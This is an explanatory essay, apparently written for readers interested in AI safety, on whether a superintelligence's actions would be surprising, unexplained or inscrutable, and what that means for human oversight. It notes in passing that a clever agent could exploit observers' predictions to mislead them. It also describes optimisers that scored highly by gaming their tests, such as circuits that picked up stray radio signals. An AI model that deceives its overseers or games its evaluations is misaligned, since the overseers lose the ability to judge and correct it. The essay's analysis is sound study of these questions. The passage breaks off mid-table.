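# Would a superintelligence's actions be inscrutable or only surprising?

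## What "surprising" and "inscrutable" mean here

A superintelligence is an agent far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but people who write about the prospect often predict that its actions would look senseless to us, happen too fast for us to follow, and control matter in ways we would take for magic. These predictions matter for whether humans could keep such an agent in check, since people can correct only what they can notice and judge. They are also separate claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

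The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

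Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually build the others, so in the long run their reach is the same. But they would look quite different to someone watching. Given enough time, a person could have had the thoughts of a speed superintelligence, but perhaps not those of a quality superintelligence.

### Vinge and the wall across the future

The idea that we couldn't understand a smarter mind owes much to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. In 1962, as a senior in high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer, which included earlier trials on chimpanzees. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and put off the "important story"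 about the man. John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, published the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966.

Vinge never wrote the important story. In a note in his later collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, he says he once tried something similar and that Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge took this as a general lesson. On a conference panel in 1982, he used the name "singularity" for the point at which technology produces minds greater than ours. His first publication about it, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, was a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the best-known version, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era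 soon after. He thought writers of "hard" science fiction had noticed first, because they tell specific stories about what technology will do. They "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to extrapolate millions of years ahead before reaching the unknowable, but now they reached it soon.

Campbell's letter and the wall are both about the difficulty of inventing the actions of a character much cleverer than the author. An author cannot do this, just as a weak chess player cannot compose a grandmaster's game. But the weak player can often follow that game with a good commentary, so the writers' difficulty doesn't show that a reader given the character's actions and a commentary would be unable to understand them.

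Vinge makes the stronger claim elsewhere. He told Blaschke (2003), in an interview for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on our side of it. In an interview with *Lightspeed*, he explains what he means by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. Twain, if brought to the twenty-first century, would understand it within a day or two of explanation, but no explanation would ever make a goldfish understand it. Vinge argues that earlier inventions left people in Twain's position and that superhuman intelligence would leave them in the goldfish's.

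That claim about what teaching can do rests on an analogy with goldfish, which someone could reasonably reject because humans have language, writing and mathematics, and can ask questions. Whether those are enough is debatable. A friend of Vinge's in robotics accepted everything else he predicted but objected to the word "unintelligible". The friend said it would not apply to anyone whose own intelligence was rising along the same curve, and he intended to be one of those people.

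### Four grades of opacity

Twain's bafflement and the goldfish's are far apart, and there is a good deal in between. Four terms cover the range.

| Grade | Meaning | Do observers know that the action works? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Observers did not predict it, but they see its point once they watch it or hear a brief explanation | Usually, once they see the point |
| Unexplained | No observer yet has an account of why the agent did it or why it works | Not necessarily |
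| Verified but not understood | Observers have shown that it is correct or effective, though no human can say why it is | Yes |
| Inscrutable | No human could understand it, even with teaching, tools and time | Possibly |

It is possible to show that an action works without understanding why it works, so an action could be both verified and inscrutable. These categories therefore don't quite form a single scale.

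The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) describes unpredictability as related to unexplainability but distinct from it. His *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an unexplainable decision as one for which nobody can give an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. That is an easier condition to meet than inscrutability, because people could still understand such a decision well enough to judge it. For example, a good teacher gives up complete accuracy by simplifying, but the pupil may still learn enough to tell a sound decision from a bad one.

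### A doctor's odd prescription

A patient whose depression has not lifted on antidepressants expects her doctor to prescribe a different one. Instead, the doctor keeps her on the current one and adds lithium, which she knows only from batteries. This is surprising, but only for the minute or so it takes the doctor to explain that lithium can strengthen an antidepressant that is failing on its own. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (2025), a review of the research, rates lithium especially useful for this purpose.

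Now suppose the doctor writes the same prescription without explaining it and leaves on holiday. Neither the patient nor the pharmacist knows the reason for it, so they can't tell whether it was a clever choice or a slip of the pen. The prescription remains unexplained until somebody reaches the doctor.

When the doctor does pick up the phone, the patient asks how lithium works. Neither the doctor nor anyone else knows. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade introduced the drug to modern psychiatry in 1949, and the major guidelines now make it the first choice for preventing relapses in mood disorders. Its mechanism remains unknown after seven decades of intensive research, according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (2025). Researchers have found that it affects virtually every biochemical system they have examined, but they can't yet tell which effects explain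 why it works. The doctor's decision to prescribe lithium is well understood even though the drug itself is only verified to work. The same act can therefore get different grades on "Why did you do that?" and "Why does it work?"

*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration will approve a drug that shows safety and some efficacy even if nobody knows how it works.

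The last grade needs a fictional example. Suppose a machine sets the patient's dose, changes it daily, and gets excellent results in trials. Suppose the reason for each change lies in the interplay of thousands of bodily variables, and no human could hold it in mind, summarise it usefully or learn it piece by piece. That prescription would be inscrutable. Lithium as doctors use it now may only be unexplained so far, as aspirin was for decades. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* dates aspirin's discovery to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995. Anyone who called aspirin inscrutable in 1990 would have been wrong, despite more than ninety years of failure to explain it.

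A good explanation of an action proves that it was never inscrutable, but even a long failure to find one proves very little. Showing that an action is inscrutable requires an argument about the limits of human minds, and people who have thought about it are unsure what such an argument would show. David Manheim, in *davidmanheim's shortform*, leaves open whether superintelligence stays bounded and mostly understandable or scales to levels no human can follow.

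### Opaque to whom, about what, and when

Philosophers of science encountered this problem with computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone can check. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, starts from Paul Humphreys's standard definition: a process is epistemically opaque to an agent *X* at a time *t* if *X* does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at *t*. It is *essentially* opaque if *X*'s nature makes it impossible to know them all. An inscrutable action is roughly one that is essentially opaque to every human.

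Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements count as relevant, or what it takes to know them. A scientist can use an instrument well without knowing most of what goes on inside it. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The four grades are rough points on that scale, and many cases will fall between them. Humphreys's two variables are still worth keeping, because people who argue about whether an action "makes sense" often have different observers or times in mind.

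The observer is the easier of the two. The silent prescription puzzled the patient and the pharmacist but was plain to the doctor. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. One reader objected that by this standard his car, phone and refrigerator were opaque too, because he didn't know how they worked. Schliesser replied that this opacity is relative to the responsible agent. The refrigerator's owner need not understand it as long as the people responsible for it do. For a superintelligence, the relevant observers are likewise the people responsible for overseeing it, with whatever experts and tools they can call on, rather than the general public.

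An action is surprising when observers try to forecast it beforehand and fail. They may still be confident of its result, and this combination is known as Vingean uncertainty. While the action is under way, an explanation helps only if it arrives soon enough to use. Schliesser defines a process as opaque if the decision-maker cannot survey its steps *in a timely manner*, so an action that an expert could work out in a week is opaque to someone with an hour to decide.

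People trying to explain an action have more time after it happens, and sometimes more evidence. Air-crash investigators, for example, use the flight recorder and the reassembled wreckage to work back to the cause. Schliesser worries that language models weaken this kind of learning. Investigators can often establish that a model's output contributed to a failure, but they may be unable to say what prompts or internal states produced that output, and nobody has built the equivalent of a flight recorder.

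Humphreys's definition leaves out the domain, which matters as much as the other two factors. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a reference page on AI alignment, uses the example of noughts and crosses. Anyone can explore that game completely, so even the greatest intelligence has no unforeseen strong move to play in it. The human body can't be explored completely in this way. Even within psychiatry, the grade differs from drug to drug, since a student can learn a simplified textbook account of how antipsychotics work, but there is no such account for lithium.

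### Three claims in one picture

In the popular picture of superintelligence, its actions would look senseless, come too fast, and show great command of matter. Vinge's essay combines all three within a few lines, where the old rules are thrown away, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and developments once thought a million years off arrive within a century. Arbital's list has separate entries for strategies that humans did not foresee, speed beyond human reaction times, and material capabilities such as self-replicating infrastructure. This separation is right because each can be true without the other two.

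The lithium patient takes a tablet a day whose working nobody understands, and there is nothing fast or technically grand about it.

Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times human speed, the figure he uses, it would do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. Nobody could keep up, but a complete record of those 32 seconds would read like a year of an ordinary person's thinking. Vinge contrasts this with "strong superhumanity", a difference in the kind of mind, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence considers only the weak kind.

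The Mark Twain example shows great command of matter without the other features. Aircraft and power stations would astonish him, even though engineers developed them slowly and wrote down how. In a day or two he would learn what they are for, though not the physics behind them.

The claims interact. Speed can make a merely surprising action opaque for as long as anyone could still stop it, and command of matter makes misjudging the action more harmful. But each claim needs different evidence. Clock speeds don't show whether humans could follow a slow explanation, and the physical limits on engineering don't show how fast a superintelligence would think or whether humans could understand it.

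These distinctions determine what an overseer could do. If a superintelligence's actions are only surprising, people can ask for the reason and judge it, provided they have time. If an action is unexplained, they can block it until they get an explanation and accept the consequences of the delay. If it is verified but not understood, they can judge it by its results, as drug regulators do, but this has limits. Because nobody knows how lithium works, for example, doctors have no laboratory test to predict who will respond to it, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version. If some actions are inscrutable, explanations won't help, and people would have to check the results, trust the agent, or forbid it to act.

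## Predicting the outcome without predicting the steps

Surprise is the mildest of the four grades. People usually illustrate the argument that a superintelligence would surprise us with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*).

1. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could make that move yourself whenever you faced the same position.
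2. Anyone who makes the same moves as Deep Blue plays as well as Deep Blue.
3. You do not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you cannot always predict its next move.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names this conclusion after Vinge and restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. That excludes noughts and crosses, where the third premise is false because perfect play is easy to learn.

The second premise holds even for a copyist who understands nothing, because playing well takes only good moves. A beginner can play two grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other, and relay each grandmaster's moves to the other. The beginner will score one point out of two without understanding the moves.

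A commenter on Arbital's page has a better objection, which is that anyone could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That's true in principle, but a person with the program, a pencil and unlimited time would also play as well as Deep Blue, so the third premise doesn't hold for them. The argument applies to people who have to predict with limited tools in limited time. A superintelligence's overseers would have computers, so the argument would apply to the overseers and their computers together, if the superintelligence could still outperform them.

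The word "always" in the conclusion matters too, because a club player can foresee many of Deep Blue's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. Two players might choose the same move 39 times out of 40 and still differ greatly in strength if the fortieth move decides the game.

### Same probabilities, opposite expectations

You can be sure that Deep Blue will beat you without being able to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a hypothetical second opponent, RandomBlue, to show how odd this combination is.

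On each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. You can always do this without overclaiming. If there are twenty legal moves and you have no idea which one it will choose, you give each of them 5%. A hypothetical player called RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. You therefore assign each move the same probability whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. But with 5% on each of twenty moves, RandomBlue is as likely to play the worst move as the best, and a child could beat it.

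Better forecasts make RandomBlue stronger, but it remains weaker than Deep Blue. Suppose you know enough chess to assign a total probability of only 5% on each turn to moves that look like blunders. RandomBlue then has only about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through a forty-move game without playing one, and most of the moves that look like blunders to you will be blunders. Deep Blue may play such moves just as often, but when it does, the move is probably good for a reason you missed.

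The same move should shift your expectations in opposite directions depending on who plays it. Suppose you give a 1% probability to a move that seems to give away a rook. If RandomBlue plays it, it drew a bad move by chance, so you take the rook and expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, you expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest and must have rated this one above every alternative, including the one you thought best. Your favourite may have been worse than you thought, but an unlikely move that beat all the others was probably much better than it looked.

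Strictly speaking, these beliefs contradict each other. The moves of a chess game determine its result, and the probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the ones before. If two opponents have the same move probabilities at every turn, and you play the same way against both, then every possible game is equally likely with either opponent, so they must win equally often. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would notice the contradiction and revise either the move probabilities or the expected result until the two agreed.

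People can hold both beliefs because they have never multiplied out the probabilities, and there are far too many possible games for them to do so. Their confidence in Deep Blue comes from its aim and its record, and they can't trace it back to individual moves. They lack logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what you already know. Most people who know how to divide don't know whether 8,633 is prime. If they find out from a calculator that it is 89 times 97, they learn something, even though the answer already followed from the rules of arithmetic.

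The AI-safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain surprising chess moves in the same way in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine which games are possible, but there are too many for either player to know them all. The stronger player knows more about them, so when that player makes an unexpected move, you learn something new about the consequences of rules you already knew.

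### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

Roman Yampolskiy has tried to prove Vinge's principle. *Unpredictability of AI* defines unpredictability as our inability to foresee "precisely and consistently" what an intelligent system will do to achieve its goals, even when we know those goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

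This extends the copying argument from chess to every domain, but someone who can predict a superintelligence in one domain need not match it in others. For example, you can predict that it will answer 408 when asked for 17 times 24 without being a superintelligence yourself. The contradiction arises only if a person could predict *all* its decisions, so the proof establishes that the person will fail to predict at least one. It doesn't establish how many they will fail to predict or whether those decisions will matter.

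Yampolskiy accepts part of this, and says that people can still use statistics to predict better than chance. He also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. The proof doesn't support that rule, and noughts and crosses is a counterexample, because the gap can be enormous without producing any surprise that matters.

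He concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still make it safer. That doesn't follow from the proof either, because a guarantee can cover everything an agent might do without identifying what it will do. For example, nobody can predict Deep Blue's next move, but we know it will be legal because its programmers built it that way. Guaranteeing that a superintelligence is safe is a serious problem for a reason other than the difficulty of predicting its steps. The real world has no list of legal moves, and nobody has shown how to build one into a superintelligence.

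### What stays predictable

Nick Bostrom had argued against general unpredictability two decades earlier, in a 1998 reply that appears in *comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He points out that Vinge's thesis is very strong, because it implies that people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, not just that they currently don't. If that were so, nobody would have a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the results of their actions.

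Bostrom makes three predictions. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, which he doubts, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. And people will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, which will determine what the world becomes. He expects the superintelligence to arrange the matter in the region it colonises to hold as much as possible of whatever it values. He calls this the track hypothesis, comparing each plausible set of values to a railway track with its own terminus.

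All three predictions are about outcomes, so Vinge's principle doesn't count against them. The third is the most informative but also the most fragile, because it assumes that the builders will succeed in giving the superintelligence the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledges this. In 1998 he treated failure as something that would require a serious mistake, and much of his 2014 book is about how easy that mistake would be to make. He also concedes that people might know the value and still be unable to work out which physical arrangement would maximise it, or to imagine what life there would feel like. He says posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in that last respect as we are to goldfish, but we could still usefully predict much of what they did.

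Yudkowsky and Soares say they couldn't predict the moves that Stockfish 17, a chess program, would make against them, but could easily predict that it would win. They extend this to AI that acts in the real world. The smarter it is, they say, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward.

We know Stockfish's goal because the rules of chess define winning. No such rule defines the goal of an AI system in the real world, so someone who doesn't know that goal can predict only that the system will achieve it, whatever it is.

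In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes what you need to know to make a confident forecast. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To do so, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to drive there, and knows the city. In other words, you need to know your friend's goal and that your friend is competent in that domain. You don't need a map, or even to know where in the city you started.

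Readers of the essay questioned whether this combination of uncertain steps and a certain result is special. One pointed out that a ball in a pinball machine also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, with no intelligence guiding it. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up. With Kasparov, as RandomBlue shows, the odds of each move are not enough, and you also need to know that he is trying to win. A third reader compared the driver to a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. This comparison shows that the combination doesn't require great intelligence, only something that adjusts its actions to reach a goal, as the driver does by taking another road when one is closed.

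Competence is also relative to the opponent. Deep Blue was almost certain to beat an amateur, but Kasparov scored 2.5 points against it in six games.

People can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. We could recognise that its metal pipes hold a shape and its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently, because these functions are useful for many purposes. We could also guess at a goal from what the machine's past actions had in common, and predict similar results in future. But these predictions are weaker than those we can make about Stockfish, and a clever agent could exploit them to mislead us.

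### A senseless-looking step as evidence

Deep Blue's opponents knew that it was strong. People are often unsure how good a new system is, so when it makes an odd move, they have to judge both the move and the system.

Suppose a strong agent plays moves that you rate as bad 10% of the time, and a weak agent does so 30% of the time. You are 95% sure that the agent in front of you is strong, and it plays one of these moves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

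P(strong, given the odd move) = (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30) = 0.095 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 86%

If you had started at 50%, the same move would have left you at 25%. The move divides the odds that the agent is strong by three in both cases, but someone who started at 19 to 1 would still think the agent is probably strong. The table shows what happens if the strange moves continue.

| Confidence beforehand that the agent is strong | After one odd move | After two | After three |
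|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 79% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 4% |

With these numbers, it takes between four and five sensible-looking moves to restore the confidence lost after one odd move.

Calculating the chance that the move itself is good takes another step. Suppose that an observer who rates a move as bad is wrong nine times out of ten if the agent is strong, and one time in ten if it is weak. Then the observer who began at 95% should think the odd move is 79% likely to be good, and the observer who began at 50% should think it is 30% likely. The first should look for the move's hidden point, and the second should assume it is a mistake. Both are reasonable even though they saw the same move on the same board, because they have different evidence about the agent's record.

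The 10% and 30% in this example depend on the observer, the kind of weakness, and the situation. A weak player who learned from the same books as you might rarely play a move that you rate as bad, in which case an odd move could be evidence of strength. If a player with several good options gives up a queen for no visible reason, you have reason to suspect a trap. If the position was already lost, the sacrifice is much weaker evidence, since the player had little to lose by gambling.

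An agent can be so capable that you should never believe it has made a mistake, even when it seems to have. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always serves its goals at least as well as the best one you can think of. An ordinary person should treat a modern chess program this way, because it will not make any mistake that person could recognise. But Arbital doesn't extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think, and says that no known agent is efficient relative to all humans outside very limited domains. Experts can also underestimate an agent. According to the Future of Life Institute, professional Go players thought AlphaGo was making mistakes.

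The same reasoning applies when an AI's answer disagrees with an expert's. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with answers, from experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so an agent's answer could differ from the expert's without being a mistake. The grading key allows for the conventions the agents chose.

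Suppose that 4% of an answer key is wrong. When an agent that is right 98% of the time disagrees with the key, the agent is right about two times in three. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a weaker model in the same test, scored 54%. When a model with that record disagrees with the key, it is right only about one time in twenty. In either case, the physicists could settle the disagreement by redoing the calculation, but people who observe an odd action in the world often have no equivalent check.

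All of this assumes that we know the agent's goal. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport and turns onto a road that leads away from it. This could be a shortcut or a wrong turn, or your friend may not be taking you to the airport. A long record of excellent driving makes a wrong turn less likely and both other explanations more likely. To choose between those two, you need evidence about what the driver wants, and an agent's wins at chess or correct answers in physics provide little evidence about its goals.

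### Strange intelligence

A track record also has to come from the right domain to support a prediction. People who do well on one kind of intellectual test tend to do fairly well on others, so an employer can learn something about a candidate's work from an exam result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this kind of inference misleads us about AI. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They reject a single scale from stupid to brilliant because there are very many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them.

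Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman ones in others. Even within one area, they expect it to mix superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. Their main examples are image classifiers, programs that label the contents of pictures. Researchers can make a good classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that people wouldn't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the program is responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, so the label isn't random even though it is wrong for our purposes. They compare this to optical illusions, which people don't take as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

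Most of these examples date from before 2020, so they are better evidence that strange errors are possible than that today's best models often make them. Chandra and colleagues' physics test gives more recent evidence that models' abilities are uneven. They think some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculation, but they also report that autonomous agents had not achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The test didn't measure other skills, such as constructing theories and choosing the right questions.

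This affects the earlier sums in two ways. First, a record in one task supports less confidence in the next. Suppose an AI has earned 95% confidence in mathematics and now gives medical advice. If you think there is a 40% chance that its record carries over, and would otherwise have 50% confidence in it, you should start at 68% (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50%). One piece of odd-looking advice then lowers your confidence to 41%. In mathematics, something equally odd would have lowered it only to 86%, so you would have good reason to keep looking for the point of what the AI did.

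Second, knowing an agent is strong may not tell you much about a particular move. The earlier example assumed that nine in ten of a strong agent's odd moves were good. If half of them were strange errors instead, you could be certain the agent is strong and its latest odd move would still have only an even chance of being good. With Arbital's efficient agents, by contrast, every apparent mistake is your own misjudgement.

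Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution sceptics that one absurd failure doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding abilities elsewhere, any more than one triumph shows that it has them. They think an AI with large gaps in its abilities is much more likely than one that beats humans at virtually everything. If a true superintelligence does arrive, it will by definition have few such gaps, and people would be right to give its odd moves more credit. But they would first have to establish that it was a superintelligence, which would require records from many different tasks.

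## Plans whose merit cannot be recognised in advance

Observers who see an agent make an odd move have only that move and the agent's record to go on. Reading the whole plan before anyone carried it out could make it much easier to judge, depending on why they didn't expect it. They may simply not have thought of it, or they may lack a fact they need to see why it works.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable to someone, in a given domain, if that person can't foresee every strategy it might use there and so can't say exactly what it is able to do. A modern chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, because the novice can't imagine everything it might play. In the wider world the program is easily containable to the same novice, who knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board.

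An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't, and can use them to form strategies that we wouldn't recognise as good even if someone showed them to us. In terms of probability, there is some good strategy *s* and some set of background facts *F* for which the observer's estimates are as follows:

- P(*s* works, given a full description of *s*) is low.
- P(*s* works, given the same description and *F*) is high.

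With ordinary uncontainability, the first probability can already be high. The observer did not list *s* as a possibility, but on reading it sees that it is good.

Chess is a borderline case of strong uncontainability. A novice may well mistake a queen sacrifice for a blunder, but everything the novice is missing follows from the rules and could be worked out with enough analysis. The clearest cases involve facts that you can't work out from what you already know.

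### How to cool a house in the tenth century

Someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house could build it somewhere cooler, divert a stream through the living room, hang wet cloth in the doorway, or keep winter ice in the cellar. A visitor from the twentieth century would immediately recognise all of these as sensible plans.

Now suppose the visitor shows them an accurate drawing of an air conditioner. The device is a closed loop of metal tube, filled with a fluid that never leaves it. One part of the tube is coiled inside the house and another outside. Between the coils, the loop has a pump on one side and a constriction on the other. Fans blow air over both coils, and nothing cold is put in. If the visitor adds that the outdoor coil gets hot, the device sounds like a heater with its hot part outside the house.

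The main fact they lack is the relation between pressure and temperature. Discover's *Reviews* (1999) explains that a substance cools when it expands and heats up when compressed. In an ordinary air conditioner, the fluid also boils and condenses, at temperatures that depend on the pressure. Propane, which some units use, boils at about 5°C under 5.5 times atmospheric pressure and at about 45°C under 15 times.

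Suppose the room is at 20°C and the street is at 37°C. The constriction keeps the pressure in the indoor coil low, so the propane there boils at 5°C and takes heat from the warmer room. The pump then compresses the vapour, which condenses in the outdoor coil at 45°C and gives up its heat to the cooler street. At every step heat has passed from something hotter to something colder, yet it has travelled from the cool room to the hot street. People in the tenth century knew from wet cloth that evaporation cools, but they didn't know that they could use pressure to choose the temperature at which it happens.

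They also lacked the electric motor, in which a current through a coil of wire near a magnet makes the coil turn, but this matters less. Once they understood pressure, they could imagine a waterwheel driving the pump, and they would think the drawing promising even without knowing what the copper wires were for. If they understood motors but not pressure, they would know only that the pump could run by itself, and would see no purpose in it.

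People who lacked the relevant facts could reasonably have dismissed the drawing of an air conditioner. Most arrangements of pumps and tubes cool nothing, and a fraud could have drawn one of those just as neatly. Without the facts, nobody could have told the two drawings apart. If someone had built both machines, people could have stood next to each and felt which one cooled the air, confirming that the air conditioner worked without understanding how. Strong uncontainability is therefore about whether people can recognise that a plan would work before anyone tries it.

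### Teachable, but too late

People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth. A child born in 950 and brought up in 1950 would have learned at school how an air conditioner works. The centuries differ in knowledge, so the air conditioner example doesn't show that any plan is beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky describes options that we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". That is true of a glimpse, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about any amount of teaching. Showing that some plans could not be taught to humans at all would take a separate argument.

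Teaching can also take a long time. A visitor from the sixteenth century would understand very little from a day's tour of a nuclear power station. They might first have to learn arithmetic, and they would need years of study with textbooks and a teacher who wanted them to understand.

A sixteenth-century gunner shown a drawing of the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima would recognise the gun barrel and the charge inside. The barrel was built to fire one piece of uranium into another, but the gunner would conclude that the bomb was a cannon with a blocked muzzle. The gunner would not know that some uranium atoms split when a particle called a neutron hits them, that each split releases energy and more neutrons, or that the splitting multiplies rapidly if enough uranium is in one place. A patient teacher could explain all this. But if the gunner's country were at war with a modern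 nuclear power, it would still lose, because nobody would explain the bomb before dropping it.

Opponents who recognise a plan early have a chance to stop it. In 1943 Norwegian saboteurs wrecked heavy water production at Vemork, a German-controlled plant, because the Allies knew that heavy water could be used in a nuclear reactor. A sixteenth-century spy would not have recognised the threat, because he would have seen only a factory that made water.

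The gunner's example assumes a lead of four centuries, but a much shorter lead can be enough to make a plan unrecognisable. In December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. A year earlier, the best physicists in the world would have lacked this crucial fact, just as the gunner did. The four-century lead is a problem if the example is meant to show who would win the war. An AI that had made that much progress before anyone noticed would already be enormously powerful, so the example assumes much of what it is supposed to show.

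### Strange designs from simple searches

An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than us. Yudkowsky notes that it could search some possibilities that people find hard to handle and still be less competent than a person overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

A recent example is the design of detectors for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. The American observatory LIGO detects them by bouncing lasers along two arms, each four kilometres long, and measuring changes in length smaller than a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program to search for better layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. The researchers simulated a grid of optical parts in which making a mirror fully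 transparent amounts to removing it, so one grid could produce a great many layouts. Their program started from thousands of mostly random settings, improved them in small steps, and favoured the best for further work. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had found about 50 layouts that beat the planned next-generation detector in simulation, even after the researchers had tuned that detector for each task.

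Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO's design. He said that if his students had brought him a design like this, he would have told them, "No, no, that's ridiculous." It took months to work out that the program had sent the light round an extra ring three kilometres long, probably exploiting a way to reduce quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail, and gave up half the sensitivity of the one they call least intuitive to get a simpler version.

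An expert could not judge the design correctly by eye, but physicists could recognise its merit before building it because the simulator already contained everything needed to show that it worked. People in the tenth century had no such tool, because nobody can write a simulator for physics they don't know. The researchers could still trust the simulator only on what it tested. When they scored designs at too few frequencies, the program got high scores by placing narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. Some of the simplified designs also had unacceptable heat noise, which the search had not penalised, so the researchers had to rework them.

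The tools also failed in an older experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, from ten transistors and without the usual capacitors. An evolutionary algorithm, which varies designs at random and keeps those that score best, tested each circuit on real hardware. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators at the target of 25,000 cycles a second. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. Each test sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady for that long.

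The oscillators that did work are the better example of a plan whose merit nobody could recognise. Bird and Layzell found it hard to establish how these circuits worked. A simulation that included all the stray electrical effects they expected in the hardware did not oscillate. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and some circuits stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. An engineer who had seen one of these circuits on paper, and checked it with that simulation, would have wrongly predicted that it would fail. A trial-and-error program with no knowledge of electronics had found it, so the success of a plan that looks senseless is, by itself, poor evidence that a great intellect devised it.

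### How rich is the real world?

Those circuits had far more to work with than the experimenters had planned. A domain with this property is called "rich". According to the reference entry *rich domain*, a domain is rich, relative to our intelligence, to the extent that it is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and its known workings don't let us easily rule out particular events or achievements. The table applies both conditions to some examples.

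| Domain | Can people find all the best strategies? | What do the known rules exclude? |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses on paper | Yes | Any win against a careful player |
| Chess on paper | No | Some things, such as a bishop changing colour |
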